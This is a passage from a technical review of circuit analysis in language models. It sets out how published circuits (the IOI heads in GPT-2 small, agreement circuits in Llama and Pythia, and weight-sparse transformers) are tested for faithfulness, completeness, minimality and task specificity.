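The algorithm also predicts that the model should do worse when both names occur twice. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompt, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher on 23% of prompts instead of 0.7%. An extra sentence about John didn't reduce performance, so the added length wasn't the cause. They concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

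The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. The paper's figure of 1.1% is their share of the roughly 2,300 pairs of head and token position, because each head belongs to the circuit only at the position where it contributes to the task.

Both percentages exclude the 12 MLP layers, the embeddings and the layer norms (the steps that rescale the stream), which Wang and colleagues never ablated in these tests. In a separate experiment, the model could still do the task with any one MLP layer ablated, except the first. When they ablated all the later MLP layers together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". The tests can therefore show at most that the 26 heads suffice while every MLP layer is running.

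### Faithfulness and completeness

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in C are intact, with the others replaced by their means over the counterfactual prompts. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

between the full model M and the circuit C. The full model's difference is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87%. This is a plain ratio, without the usual correction for the fully ablated model. The correction should hardly matter here, because with every head ablated nothing carries the names to the last token, and the average difference should be about zero.

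Their completeness test damages the circuit and the model in the same way and compares them again. For every subset K of the circuit's heads, the incompleteness score

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

should be small, where ∖ means "without". This is the comparison that exposed the missing B in the A-B-C model, with K = {A}.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, they removed whole classes such as all the name movers, and they built subsets greedily. At each greedy step, they drew ten of the remaining heads at random and added the one that most increased the incompleteness score. The random and class-wise subsets gave small scores, but the greedy ones gave scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. (That this equals the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.)

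Completeness requires a small score for every subset, and the greedy subsets have large ones, so the circuit is incomplete. What is missing is hard to say because these subsets mix heads from different classes. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit responds like the model to the kinds of damage Wang and colleagues had reason to expect, but not to the worst damage they could find.

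A naive circuit has only 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, probably because it leaves out the two negative name movers. Removing these from the full circuit raises its logit difference by about 1.5, which can offset what the naive circuit loses by leaving out helpful heads.

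The naive circuit does worse on completeness. Without its name movers, it has no heads left to write the answer, while the full model still has its backup heads. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads revealed this gap, but both circuits did about equally badly on greedily chosen subsets. The naive circuit would therefore have looked better on faithfulness alone, even though it leaves out ten of the heads that directly affect the output.

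In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna and colleagues argue that many circuits can reach a given level of faithfulness, but few should be both faithful and complete. They wanted to show that their EAP-IG circuits are complete, but found this hard to test. Comparing them with hand-made circuits doesn't solve the problem, since those may also be unreliable.

### Minimality

Removing one head at a time misses heads that can replace each other, so Wang and colleagues allow other heads to go first. A head v passes if there is some set K of other heads in the circuit for which

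|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

is large. They chose a separate K for each head, usually the rest of its class. The table gives five of the 26 results.

| Head | Heads removed first (K) | Logit difference without K | Without K and the head | Change, relative to 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, duplicate-token | The other two duplicate-token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | −37% |
| 9.9, name mover | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | −10% |
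| 9.6, name mover | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | +6% |
| 10.7, negative name mover | The other negative name mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | +26% |
| 9.0, backup name mover | All other name movers, including backups and negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | −1% |

Every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. This test is easy to pass, because there are about 33 million possible sets K for each head and only one has to produce a change that large. Wang and colleagues also set no baseline, so it is unclear how many heads outside the circuit would reach 1%. Because the test uses the absolute value of the change, a head can pass even if it makes the circuit worse, as head 9.6 does once the other two name movers are removed.

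K is empty in the second row, so that row also gives the whole circuit's score, 2.62. This is 74% of the full model's score, which doesn't match the 87% from the faithfulness test. Anyone who reproduces the circuit should probably recompute both numbers with the same prompts and means.

The minimality test can also be used to prune a circuit. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which of seven boxes contains which object. Their search returned 90 heads. For each head, they greedily built a set K of other heads to remove from the circuit, and dropped the head if it improved the accuracy of the remaining circuit by less than 1%. The 72 heads left after pruning, with all MLP layers intact, matched the full model's accuracy of 0.66.

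As a control, Prakash and colleagues tested ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each token position as the 72-head circuit. The random circuits' average accuracy was 0.00, below the 0.14 expected from picking one of the seven objects at random, so they had apparently stopped naming objects from the prompt. The control shows that not just any 72 heads would work, but it doesn't show how many of the circuit's heads help to find the right box and how many only keep the model answering with an object.

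The same 72 heads also kept 88–97% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of the model. But when Prakash and colleagues repeated the search on the two versions trained on arithmetic, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The smaller circuit was therefore no longer complete.

### Removing the circuit from the model

Many papers use "completeness" for the much cheaper test from the first section, which scores the rest of the model with the circuit ablated. Arora and colleagues, following earlier work by Marks and colleagues, define it as

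completeness(C) = (m(M ∖ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M ∖ C) is the score with only the circuit ablated. A lower number is better, which is easy to misread.

This test is a special case of the one by Wang and colleagues. If K is the entire circuit, then C ∖ K is empty, and the incompleteness score becomes the gap between the fully ablated model and the model without the circuit. A circuit that passes for every K must therefore pass this test, but the reverse doesn't hold. This test needs less computation, but it only exposes a missing route that is entirely separate from the circuit, not one that depends on a component in the circuit, like B in the A-B-C model.

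*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) praises the three criteria of Wang and colleagues but criticises how they test faithfulness and completeness. It scores completeness by how well everything outside the circuit performs the task. Chen and colleagues keep the original completeness test, which suits their aim of recovering all the inputs to an OR gate. Readers therefore need to check which test a paper's completeness score comes from.

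*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses the test that takes less compute. It describes a language model intended as a testbed for interpretability, and a circuit of 11 neurons that makes the model predict the word "eat" on a single prompt. The search added neurons until the circuit met both criteria, and ended with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. The completeness of 0.2 means that the rest of the model still had some ability to predict the word. The same procedure found separate circuits for 15 other prompts, and 14 of them reached a faithfulness of 0.95 with at most 50 neurons. The median circuit had 12 neurons. A small number of neurons is therefore enough for one prompt at a time, but a circuit for a whole task would have to cover all its prompts at once and might be much larger.

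### Hypothesis tests on six published circuits

A gap of 0.46 or an effect of 1% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements into statistical tests with explicit null hypotheses. They applied them to six circuits:

- two Tracr circuits with a known right answer, one that reverses a sequence and the one that computes the share of x's
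- the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence in a small transformer
- the Docstring circuit
- the IOI circuit
- the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73

Three of the tests are strict. Each has the null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit passes if the data give no good reason to reject that hypothesis.

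| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40–60% of prompts | Both Tracr circuits |
| Independence | The scores of the model without the circuit are statistically independent of the full model's scores | Both Tracr circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Removing an edge of the circuit changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, in over 90% of comparisons | Both Tracr circuits, induction, Docstring |

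IOI and Greater-Than failed all three. (The caption of the results table in the paper describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, but the text makes clear that a tick is a pass.)

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues added a random path from input to output to the circuit, assumed that it did nothing useful, and measured how much the score changed when they removed one of the path's edges. They repeated this thousands of times to get a baseline for irrelevant edges, which the 1% rule lacks. A circuit failed if at least one of its edges mattered no more than the edges from the random paths, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

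Shi and colleagues then removed edges from the failed circuits, starting with the least important. The Greater-Than circuit lost about half its edges and the IOI circuit about a fifth without becoming noticeably less faithful. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who tested heads, not edges, and allowed other heads to be absent. Shi and colleagues count an edge as superfluous if it matters only when another route is missing, whereas Wang and colleagues count such a head as necessary. A circuit that includes the model's backups will therefore tend to fail Shi and colleagues' test because of parts it needs for completeness.

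The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit whose logit difference is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half would pass, while one that is 0.1 too low on every prompt would fail. With few prompts, a poor circuit can pass the strict tests of equivalence and independence because there isn't enough evidence against it, and with very many, even a tiny deviation from the ideal can make a circuit fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often a bad circuit passes these two tests.

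Their two other tests compare the circuit with random ones and are easier to pass. In these tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special, and the circuit passes if that hypothesis is rejected. To pass the sufficiency test, the circuit has to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and Docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30%. These results are less impressive than they sound, because a large random circuit is likely to lack at least one edge that the task requires. They do show that the published circuits contain the important edges in a far smaller set.

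A circuit passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits found in trained models passed when Shi and colleagues drew the random edges from outside the circuit. The Docstring circuit failed when they drew the edges from the entire model, where a random set can include some of the circuit's own edges.

They also found that, for IOI and Greater-Than, replacing every edge in the model with counterfactual values did less harm than replacing only the circuit's edges. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. A mixture of real and counterfactual signals can evidently hurt the score more than a consistent set of counterfactual ones. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore, by itself, poor evidence of the circuit's quality, especially with counterfactual values.

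### Whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits

Most searches choose between candidate circuits by their faithfulness, assuming that a higher score means a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on pairs of circuits of the same size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. They then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 held-out prompts, with everything outside the circuit resampled from other prompts. For Greater-Than, any valid year counted as the right answer. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the full model less often on the held-out prompts.

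They ran four search methods 30 times each on IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and a task in which GPT-2 small predicts the letters of an acronym. Edge-SP, the last method in the table, learns a mask over the edges.

| Search method | Pairs misranked, resampling | Average loss in those pairs | Pairs misranked, zeros | Average loss in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, edges | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
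| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The losses, measured in percentage points of held-out performance, are small under resampling. Each circuit is tested on 100 held-out prompts with three different replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one or two points is about three to six answers out of 300. Many of the misranked pairs are probably circuits of nearly equal quality, whose order could easily differ between two samples of 100 prompts. KL divergence and agreement on the answer also measure different things. Geng and colleagues note that a small change can flip a close decision, while a larger one elsewhere leaves the answer unchanged.

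Some errors are too large for this explanation. In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced some components of the published circuits. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits. In 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs, the circuit ranked higher was at least 5 points worse. Logit difference and probability made similar mistakes, so switching to either score would not fix the problem.

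The high rates under zero ablation call for more caution because the held-out measure always uses resampling. They partly reflect that a circuit can do well with one replacement value and badly with another.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the whole model, but the test replaces the signals from outside the circuit. A circuit can therefore score well because the replacements disrupt it less, rather than because it contains more of the real computation. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a held-out gap of at least half a point. They then restored some of the model's original signals to both circuits in each pair and computed faithfulness again. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that made the better circuit rank higher, and confirmed the reversal on held-out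 prompts. In 60 cases, restoring the signals to about 5% of the receiving components, typically one component, was enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking. But the search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, and the figure of 96 is hard to judge without also knowing how often such a search overturns a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues add that the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute by itself, so they don't propose this as a new way to score circuits.

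They also measure quality only by behaviour under ablation. A circuit can give the same answers as the model through a different mechanism, so the experiment can't establish which circuit is closer to the one the model uses. Given these results, large differences in faithfulness still count as evidence, but a difference of a few points between two circuits of equal size is a weak reason to prefer one.

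The published IOI circuit, which has 963 edges in this experiment, gave the same answer as the model on 99% of held-out prompts. A circuit can agree with the model this often and still fail every strict test by Shi and colleagues, as this one does, because a lower logit difference rarely changes which name ranks highest. The published Docstring circuit agreed with its model on only 34% of held-out prompts.

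### Whether the circuit is specific to the task

A circuit can pass tests of sufficiency and necessity because it contains components that the model needs for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, by Li and Subramani, tests for this by ablating each task's circuit and measuring the damage to the other tasks as well. The experiment covers five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours in the prompt, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

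For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. The specificity gap is

(accuracy lost on task A without A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on task A without another task's circuit)

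| Components counted | Ranking method | Specificity gap | Share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and whole MLP layers | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

When the circuits were made up of heads and MLP layers, ablating another task's circuit harmed a task almost as much as ablating its own. For five of the six tasks, these circuits had passed the usual comparison with random components of the same number and type. This comparison therefore can't establish that a circuit is specific to its task, because components that every task needs would pass it too.

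The overlap comes mainly from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One head attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to relevant tokens whatever the task. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For addition, these components were specific to the task. Ablating them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, the ablation harmed performance on the remaining tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

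Circuits of single neurons were much more specific, but they varied from prompt to prompt. The neurons that recurred in at least half the prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. The IOI neuron circuit was not specific, since ablating it did not change IOI accuracy. A claim such as "these neurons do the task" may therefore hold for individual prompts even if no single set of neurons covers the task.

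Zeroing several MLP layers could break a model so badly that it fails every task, which would by itself produce a gap near zero. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because Li and Subramani's conclusions held when they replaced activations with their means instead of zeros. Part of the shared set may also reflect what EAP-IG tends to rank highly, since EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56, where 1 means identical) than the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task (0.23).

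The finding doesn't carry over directly to circuits made only of heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer running, so including the MLP layers that all tasks share can't explain the score of their 26 heads. But some of these heads are also used outside IOI. On repeated sequences of random tokens, they found that most of the name movers, including the backups, also help to predict the next token, while the negative name movers work against that prediction. Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in the larger GPT-2 medium, 78% of the heads in the IOI circuit also belong to the circuit for a task about the colours of objects. They took this as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani reply that a shared component could also be one that any task needs.

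## Tasks on which a small set of heads or neurons is enough

Neuron circuits can be specific to a task, but Li and Subramani found that the neurons often change from one prompt to the next. A fixed set of neurons is more likely to be enough if the prompts are nearly alike and the answer depends on a single property of the input, as in subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has", and this choice depends only on whether the subject is plural.

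### About 200 neurons for agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues searched for subject-verb agreement circuits in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates from an existing benchmark. The simplest template is a subject alone ("The parents"), and the others add a prepositional phrase or a relative clause. For each template, they ranked the MLP neurons by attribution score on 300 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural. They kept the highest-ranked neurons, set the others to their mean activations, and measured the logit difference between the two verb forms on 40 held-out pairs.

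With neurons ranked by RelP, about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so a six-token prompt has about 2.75 million units, and 200 is less than 0.01% of them.

All the units in this experiment are MLP neurons, so the attention heads apparently kept running even in the "fully ablated" model that defines a faithfulness of 0. A score near 1 therefore means the 200 neurons recover nearly everything the MLP layers contribute to the choice of verb. The neurons couldn't do the task without attention, which has to carry the subject's number to the last token.

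The replacement values also help keep the circuit small. Because the templates are so narrow, the mean activations mainly lack the grammatical number of the particular subject, and the circuit only has to restore that.

**Activations and outputs.** Earlier comparisons counted the output coordinates of an MLP layer, the 4,096 numbers it adds to the residual stream, as the units. When Arora and colleagues used neuron activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, even though each layer has more neurons than output coordinates. A neuron's activation is one number, but it multiplies a vector that can change all 4,096 coordinates. If one neuron detects plural subjects, a circuit made of activations needs only one unit to include it, while its effect may be spread over thousands of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that individual neurons take on distinct roles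 because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which it does not do for output coordinates.

**Sparse autoencoders.** Many researchers avoid neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. When Arora and colleagues ranked components with integrated gradients, they needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features to reach the same scores. Ranking with RelP closed this gap. If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs, because the circuit could include their reconstruction error, a whole vector, as one node. The results were similar in Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion parameters, and wider SAEs made little difference.

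A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections, or edges. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. They also concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The evidence is limited to templates. Arora and colleagues repeated the search without counterfactual prompts, because real text rarely comes in pairs, and neuron activations again gave smaller circuits than the layers' outputs. This shows that the method doesn't need paired prompts. However, the sentences came from the same four templates, so the experiment doesn't show that 200 neurons would be enough for agreement in ordinary text. Each template also had its own circuit, so a single circuit for all four might be larger.

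In another experiment, they asked the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of a single neuron by factors from 0 to 2. On most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The answer is evidently sensitive to that neuron, but the neuron can't produce it alone, since the circuit they traced for the Dallas question has 257 neurons.

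### One leading attention head in Pythia

In the Pythia models, a few late heads are mostly responsible for carrying the subject's grammatical number to the end of the prompt. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* tracks subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b, which has 128 heads, and through ten training runs of Pythia-410m, which has 384. The prompts resemble "The key to the cabinet", and the score is the log-probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

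The researchers measured a head's necessity by how much of this score was lost when they replaced the head's output with its mean. They measured sufficiency by pasting in the head's output from the paired prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", and seeing how far the model's preference moved towards the other verb. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, a single head in layer 13, L13H7, scored 67% on necessity and 68% on sufficiency.

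After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1b chose the right verbs for 99% of the pairs, and two heads in layer 15 carried almost all of the signal. By step 18,000, L13H7 had become the most important head, and it remained so to the end of training, when accuracy was 95%. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end. A list of important heads therefore describes one checkpoint of one training run, and these heads can change while accuracy stays about the same.

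The number of neurons at the subject needed to reach 50% on both measures usually fell during training, but not steadily. In Pythia-1b it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, so small differences in these counts mean little.

The circuit assembled for the final Pythia-1b consists of L13H7, ten neurons at the subject and eight at the last token. Ablating it lowered the score from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Replacing its activations with those from the paired prompt lowered the score to −2.29. Changing the subject in the prompt gives −3.48, so the sufficiency is 83%. L13H7 alone accounts for most of both figures, and the 18 neurons add 11 percentage points to the necessity and 15 to the sufficiency.

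The researchers chose the 18 neurons from a region of about 115,000, which excludes the first MLP layer because ablating that layer at the subject does general damage to the model. Ablating the entire region along with L13H7 raised necessity only to 83%, and pasting in all the region's activations raised sufficiency to 88%. The circuit also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with 73% necessity and 82% sufficiency, but it failed on templates that ended in an adverb.

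These percentages aren't comparable with the faithfulness scores for Llama, because the rest of the model kept running outside the circuit. The researchers don't claim the circuit is complete. One of the two early heads in layer 15 still carries some of the signal at the end of training, and so do neurons at the preposition. They also chose some neurons by hand, so a more systematic search might find a smaller or better set.

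### Eight components for a single prediction

A circuit for a single prediction, including one on ordinary text, can be much smaller than the agreement circuits, which have to work across many prompts. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small on web text and studied next-token predictions to which it gave a probability of at least 30%. His components are MLP neurons and attention channels, which are the 64 values each head computes before writing to the residual stream. The model has 36,864 neurons and 9,216 channels, for a total of 46,080 components.

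Oskin reports three median counts:

- The direct contributions of 53 components add up to 90% of what all components together add to the predicted token's logit.
- Removing the 13 components with the largest contributions changes the prediction.
- Eight components are enough to produce the same token when he sets all the others at that position to zero.

The 13 components are necessary as a group, not individually. For some predictions, removing top-ranked components never changed the answer, no matter how many were removed. The median excludes these predictions.

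**Signed and absolute accounting.** The figure of 53 depends on what counts as 100%. Suppose that five components add 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to the right token's logit, 2,000 others add 0.01 each, and another 2,000 subtract 0.01 each. The small contributions cancel, which leaves a net total of 5. One can take 90% of this net total, of the positive contributions only, or of the sum of all absolute values:

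| What counts as 100% | Total in the example | Components needed for 90% | Median in Oskin's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sum | 5 | 4 | 53 |
| Positive contributions | 25 | 1,755 | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 45 | 3,555 | 23,971 |

For the net sum, the four largest contributions reach 4.5. For the absolute values, the target is 40.5. The five large components supply only 5, so the other 35.5 must come from 3,550 small ones. The attributions are identical in all three rows. In Oskin's model, the contributions against the predicted token are typically twenty times the net sum, so the choice of sum changes the number of components by a factor of about 450.

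Oskin argues that the net sum is the right total because most of the cancelling contributions are a by-product of moving and organising information in the stream. In support, he shows that a fixed linear function of a layer's input accounts for about three quarters of what the layer adds, whatever the model is about to predict. But even when a count based on the net sum is small, the other components may still be active. In the example, removing 500 of the components that subtract 0.01 would double the logit, so the four largest components supply 90% of the answer only as long as the rest keep cancelling each other.

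Attribution can't show which total is more meaningful, so the ablation results matter more. Removing up to 128 random components changed at most 5% of the predictions, while removing the 128 with the largest contributions changed nearly all of them. This supports the claim that a small group of components has an unusually large effect.

To find the sufficient set of eight components, Oskin starts from the smallest top-ranked group whose removal changes the prediction. He keeps only this group and, if the predicted token is no longer the model's top choice, adds the components that supply the group's missing inputs. Once the token is the top choice again, he removes every component the set doesn't need. He excluded the 12% of 150 predictions that the token embedding alone got right, and the search succeeded on 115 of the remaining 132 or so. In a 24-layer model, the search also found sets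 for most predictions, but for a minority it used up a search budget ten times larger without reaching a definite answer.

Eight random components did not reproduce the token on any of the 115 predictions, and the eight components with the largest contributions did so on only 7%. The search does better because it checks at every step whether the known answer still ranks first. It shows that a small sufficient set exists, but it can't predict the model's output. In twelve models trained by other groups, with 124 million to seven billion parameters, the sufficient sets had between two and 16 components.

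Replacing the removed outputs with zeros doesn't seem to explain why the sets are so small. In a simpler version of the search, Oskin found a median set of 16 components with zeros and 18 with the linear function's predictions instead. But the criterion is lenient, because the token only has to stay ahead of every other token, and ablating the rest of the components at the position removes much of the support for its competitors.

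The biggest limitation is that the ablation covers only one token position. All earlier positions run normally, so the attention channels in the set can read results computed by components that the count leaves out. In IOI, for example, a circuit at the last token could use the signal that "John" is a repetition without including any of the heads that computed it earlier in the prompt. When Oskin traced the components' inputs back through the model, the set grew to 1–3% of all components, which would be roughly 460 to 1,380 in the 12-layer model.

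The counts also depend on the unit and on the quality of the model. Counting whole heads instead of channels reduces the number of components that supply 90% of the net sum from 53 to 24. A very small circuit can be a sign of a bad model. In a training run that had gone badly wrong, a single component supplied 90%, and removing it changed the prediction.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

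Researchers can train a model so that its circuits are likely to be small, instead of searching for small circuits in an ordinary model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

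The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while reaching a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. The nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the individual points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They replaced each removed node at every token position with its mean over the training text. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense model that predicts code equally well. Removing the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

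The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second neuron in the same layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal.
4. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model outputs.

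A circuit for closing nested lists gives better evidence that the model uses what the search found. It measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all tokens so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the average would become too weak in longer lists, which were outside the original task. The complete model did fail on those lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

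Making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but, if the total number of parameters is fixed, worsens the model's general predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it more capable and its circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They call the models extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the best language models. The results are also weak evidence about circuit size in ordinary models, because the circuits in the dense model were 16 times larger.

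A replication on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirms part of the result but questions the search method. Among models trained on short stories, sparse models had smaller circuits on a pronoun task and a simplified version of IOI. On a task about question marks, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

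The author then tried a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes gave the right answer with more than 95% probability, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The real pronoun task took about ten nodes. Selecting which nodes to keep can evidently create behaviour that the full model doesn't have. Running the search on a nonsense version of a task is therefore a useful control, because it shows how small a circuit the method can find for behaviour the full model lacks.

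The simplified IOI task had a similar problem. The model had to choose the pronoun that matches the first of two names, but the prompts in the search always paired a man with a woman, so choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name worked equally well. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the 77 successful circuits gave it almost none. These circuits used a shortcut that the full model could not have been relying on.

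These tests set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their mean values. The author thinks means might have produced more faithful circuits, but with means the pronoun circuit had about 100 nodes. The circuits were also small because of the rescaling before the output. A circuit writes less to the stream than the full model does, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. With the scale fixed at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

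The author concludes that the search is flawed, not that training with sparse weights fails to produce simple mechanisms. This seems right, and the successful prediction about long lists still stands. Circuits found by ranking, like those for agreement in Llama, are probably less vulnerable, because ranking doesn't directly optimise the circuit's score.

### Two heads trained only for IOI

The smallest example comes from a model trained on only one task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced IOI to sequences such as "John Mary Mary", which the model has to complete with "John". A transformer with one layer, two attention heads and no MLP got every sequence right. With only one head, the model gave each name a probability of about 50%.

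The two heads roughly divide the work into a sum and a difference. One raises the logits of both names in the prompt, and the other raises the right name's logit and lowers the wrong one's. If each effect has a size of 1, the right name's logit rises by 2, while the logits of the wrong name and of names that aren't in the prompt don't change. The division is inexact because the second head also contributes to the sum.

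Here the circuit is the entire model, so there is nothing outside it to ablate. Adhikari suggests that the 26-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small may be more complex than necessary because the model has to handle many other tasks. That is possible, but the small model also has a much easier task. The task uses only six names, always in the same positions, and all 60 possible sequences were in the training data. The experiment shows how few heads this version of IOI requires, but does not estimate how many GPT-2 small needs to find the right name in an English sentence.

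### What the small circuits have in common

| Model and task | Circuit | Result | Replacement value | What else kept running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, agreement | About 200 neurons | Faithfulness near 1, completeness near 0 | Mean | Apparently all attention heads |
| Pythia-1b, agreement | 18 neurons and one head | 78% necessity, 83% sufficiency | Mean for necessity, paired prompt for sufficiency | Everything outside the circuit |
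| 12-layer model, one prediction | Eight neurons or channels | Same top token | Zero | All earlier token positions |
| Weight-sparse transformer, closing strings | 12 nodes, nine edges | Near-perfect on the task | Mean over training text | No other nodes |
| Two-head model, symbolic IOI | Two heads | 100% accuracy | None | Nothing else in the model |

In every row, the answer is a single token. In all but the third row, the prompts are narrow and the model chooses between two options. The third row uses ordinary text and the whole vocabulary, but allows a different circuit for each prediction.

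A choice between two options, such as singular or plural, requires only one bit of information. In Pythia-1b, one direction in the output of head L13H7 had about the same effect as the head's full 256-dimensional output. The score also compares only two forms of the same verb, so the circuit doesn't have to predict that a verb comes next or which verb fits the sentence.

The claim that two hundred neurons carry agreement is therefore about how the model chooses between two given verb forms. One could test a broader claim by keeping the same neurons and measuring how often the right verb is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, on sentences that don't come from the templates.

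## Tasks on which the circuit is large or spread across many components

Most of the small circuits above only choose between two tokens, but a two-way choice doesn't guarantee a small circuit. When Qwen3-4B labels a sentence "foo" or "bar" from examples in the prompt, it also chooses between two tokens, yet Gao and Gao found no short list of heads that reproduces its margin. Short lists have also been inadequate for copying repeated text, mathematical reasoning and simple operations on strings of bits. Some of these tasks probably do depend on many components, but for others a small circuit may exist that the ranking missed.

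### Labelling sentences with 79 heads or 189

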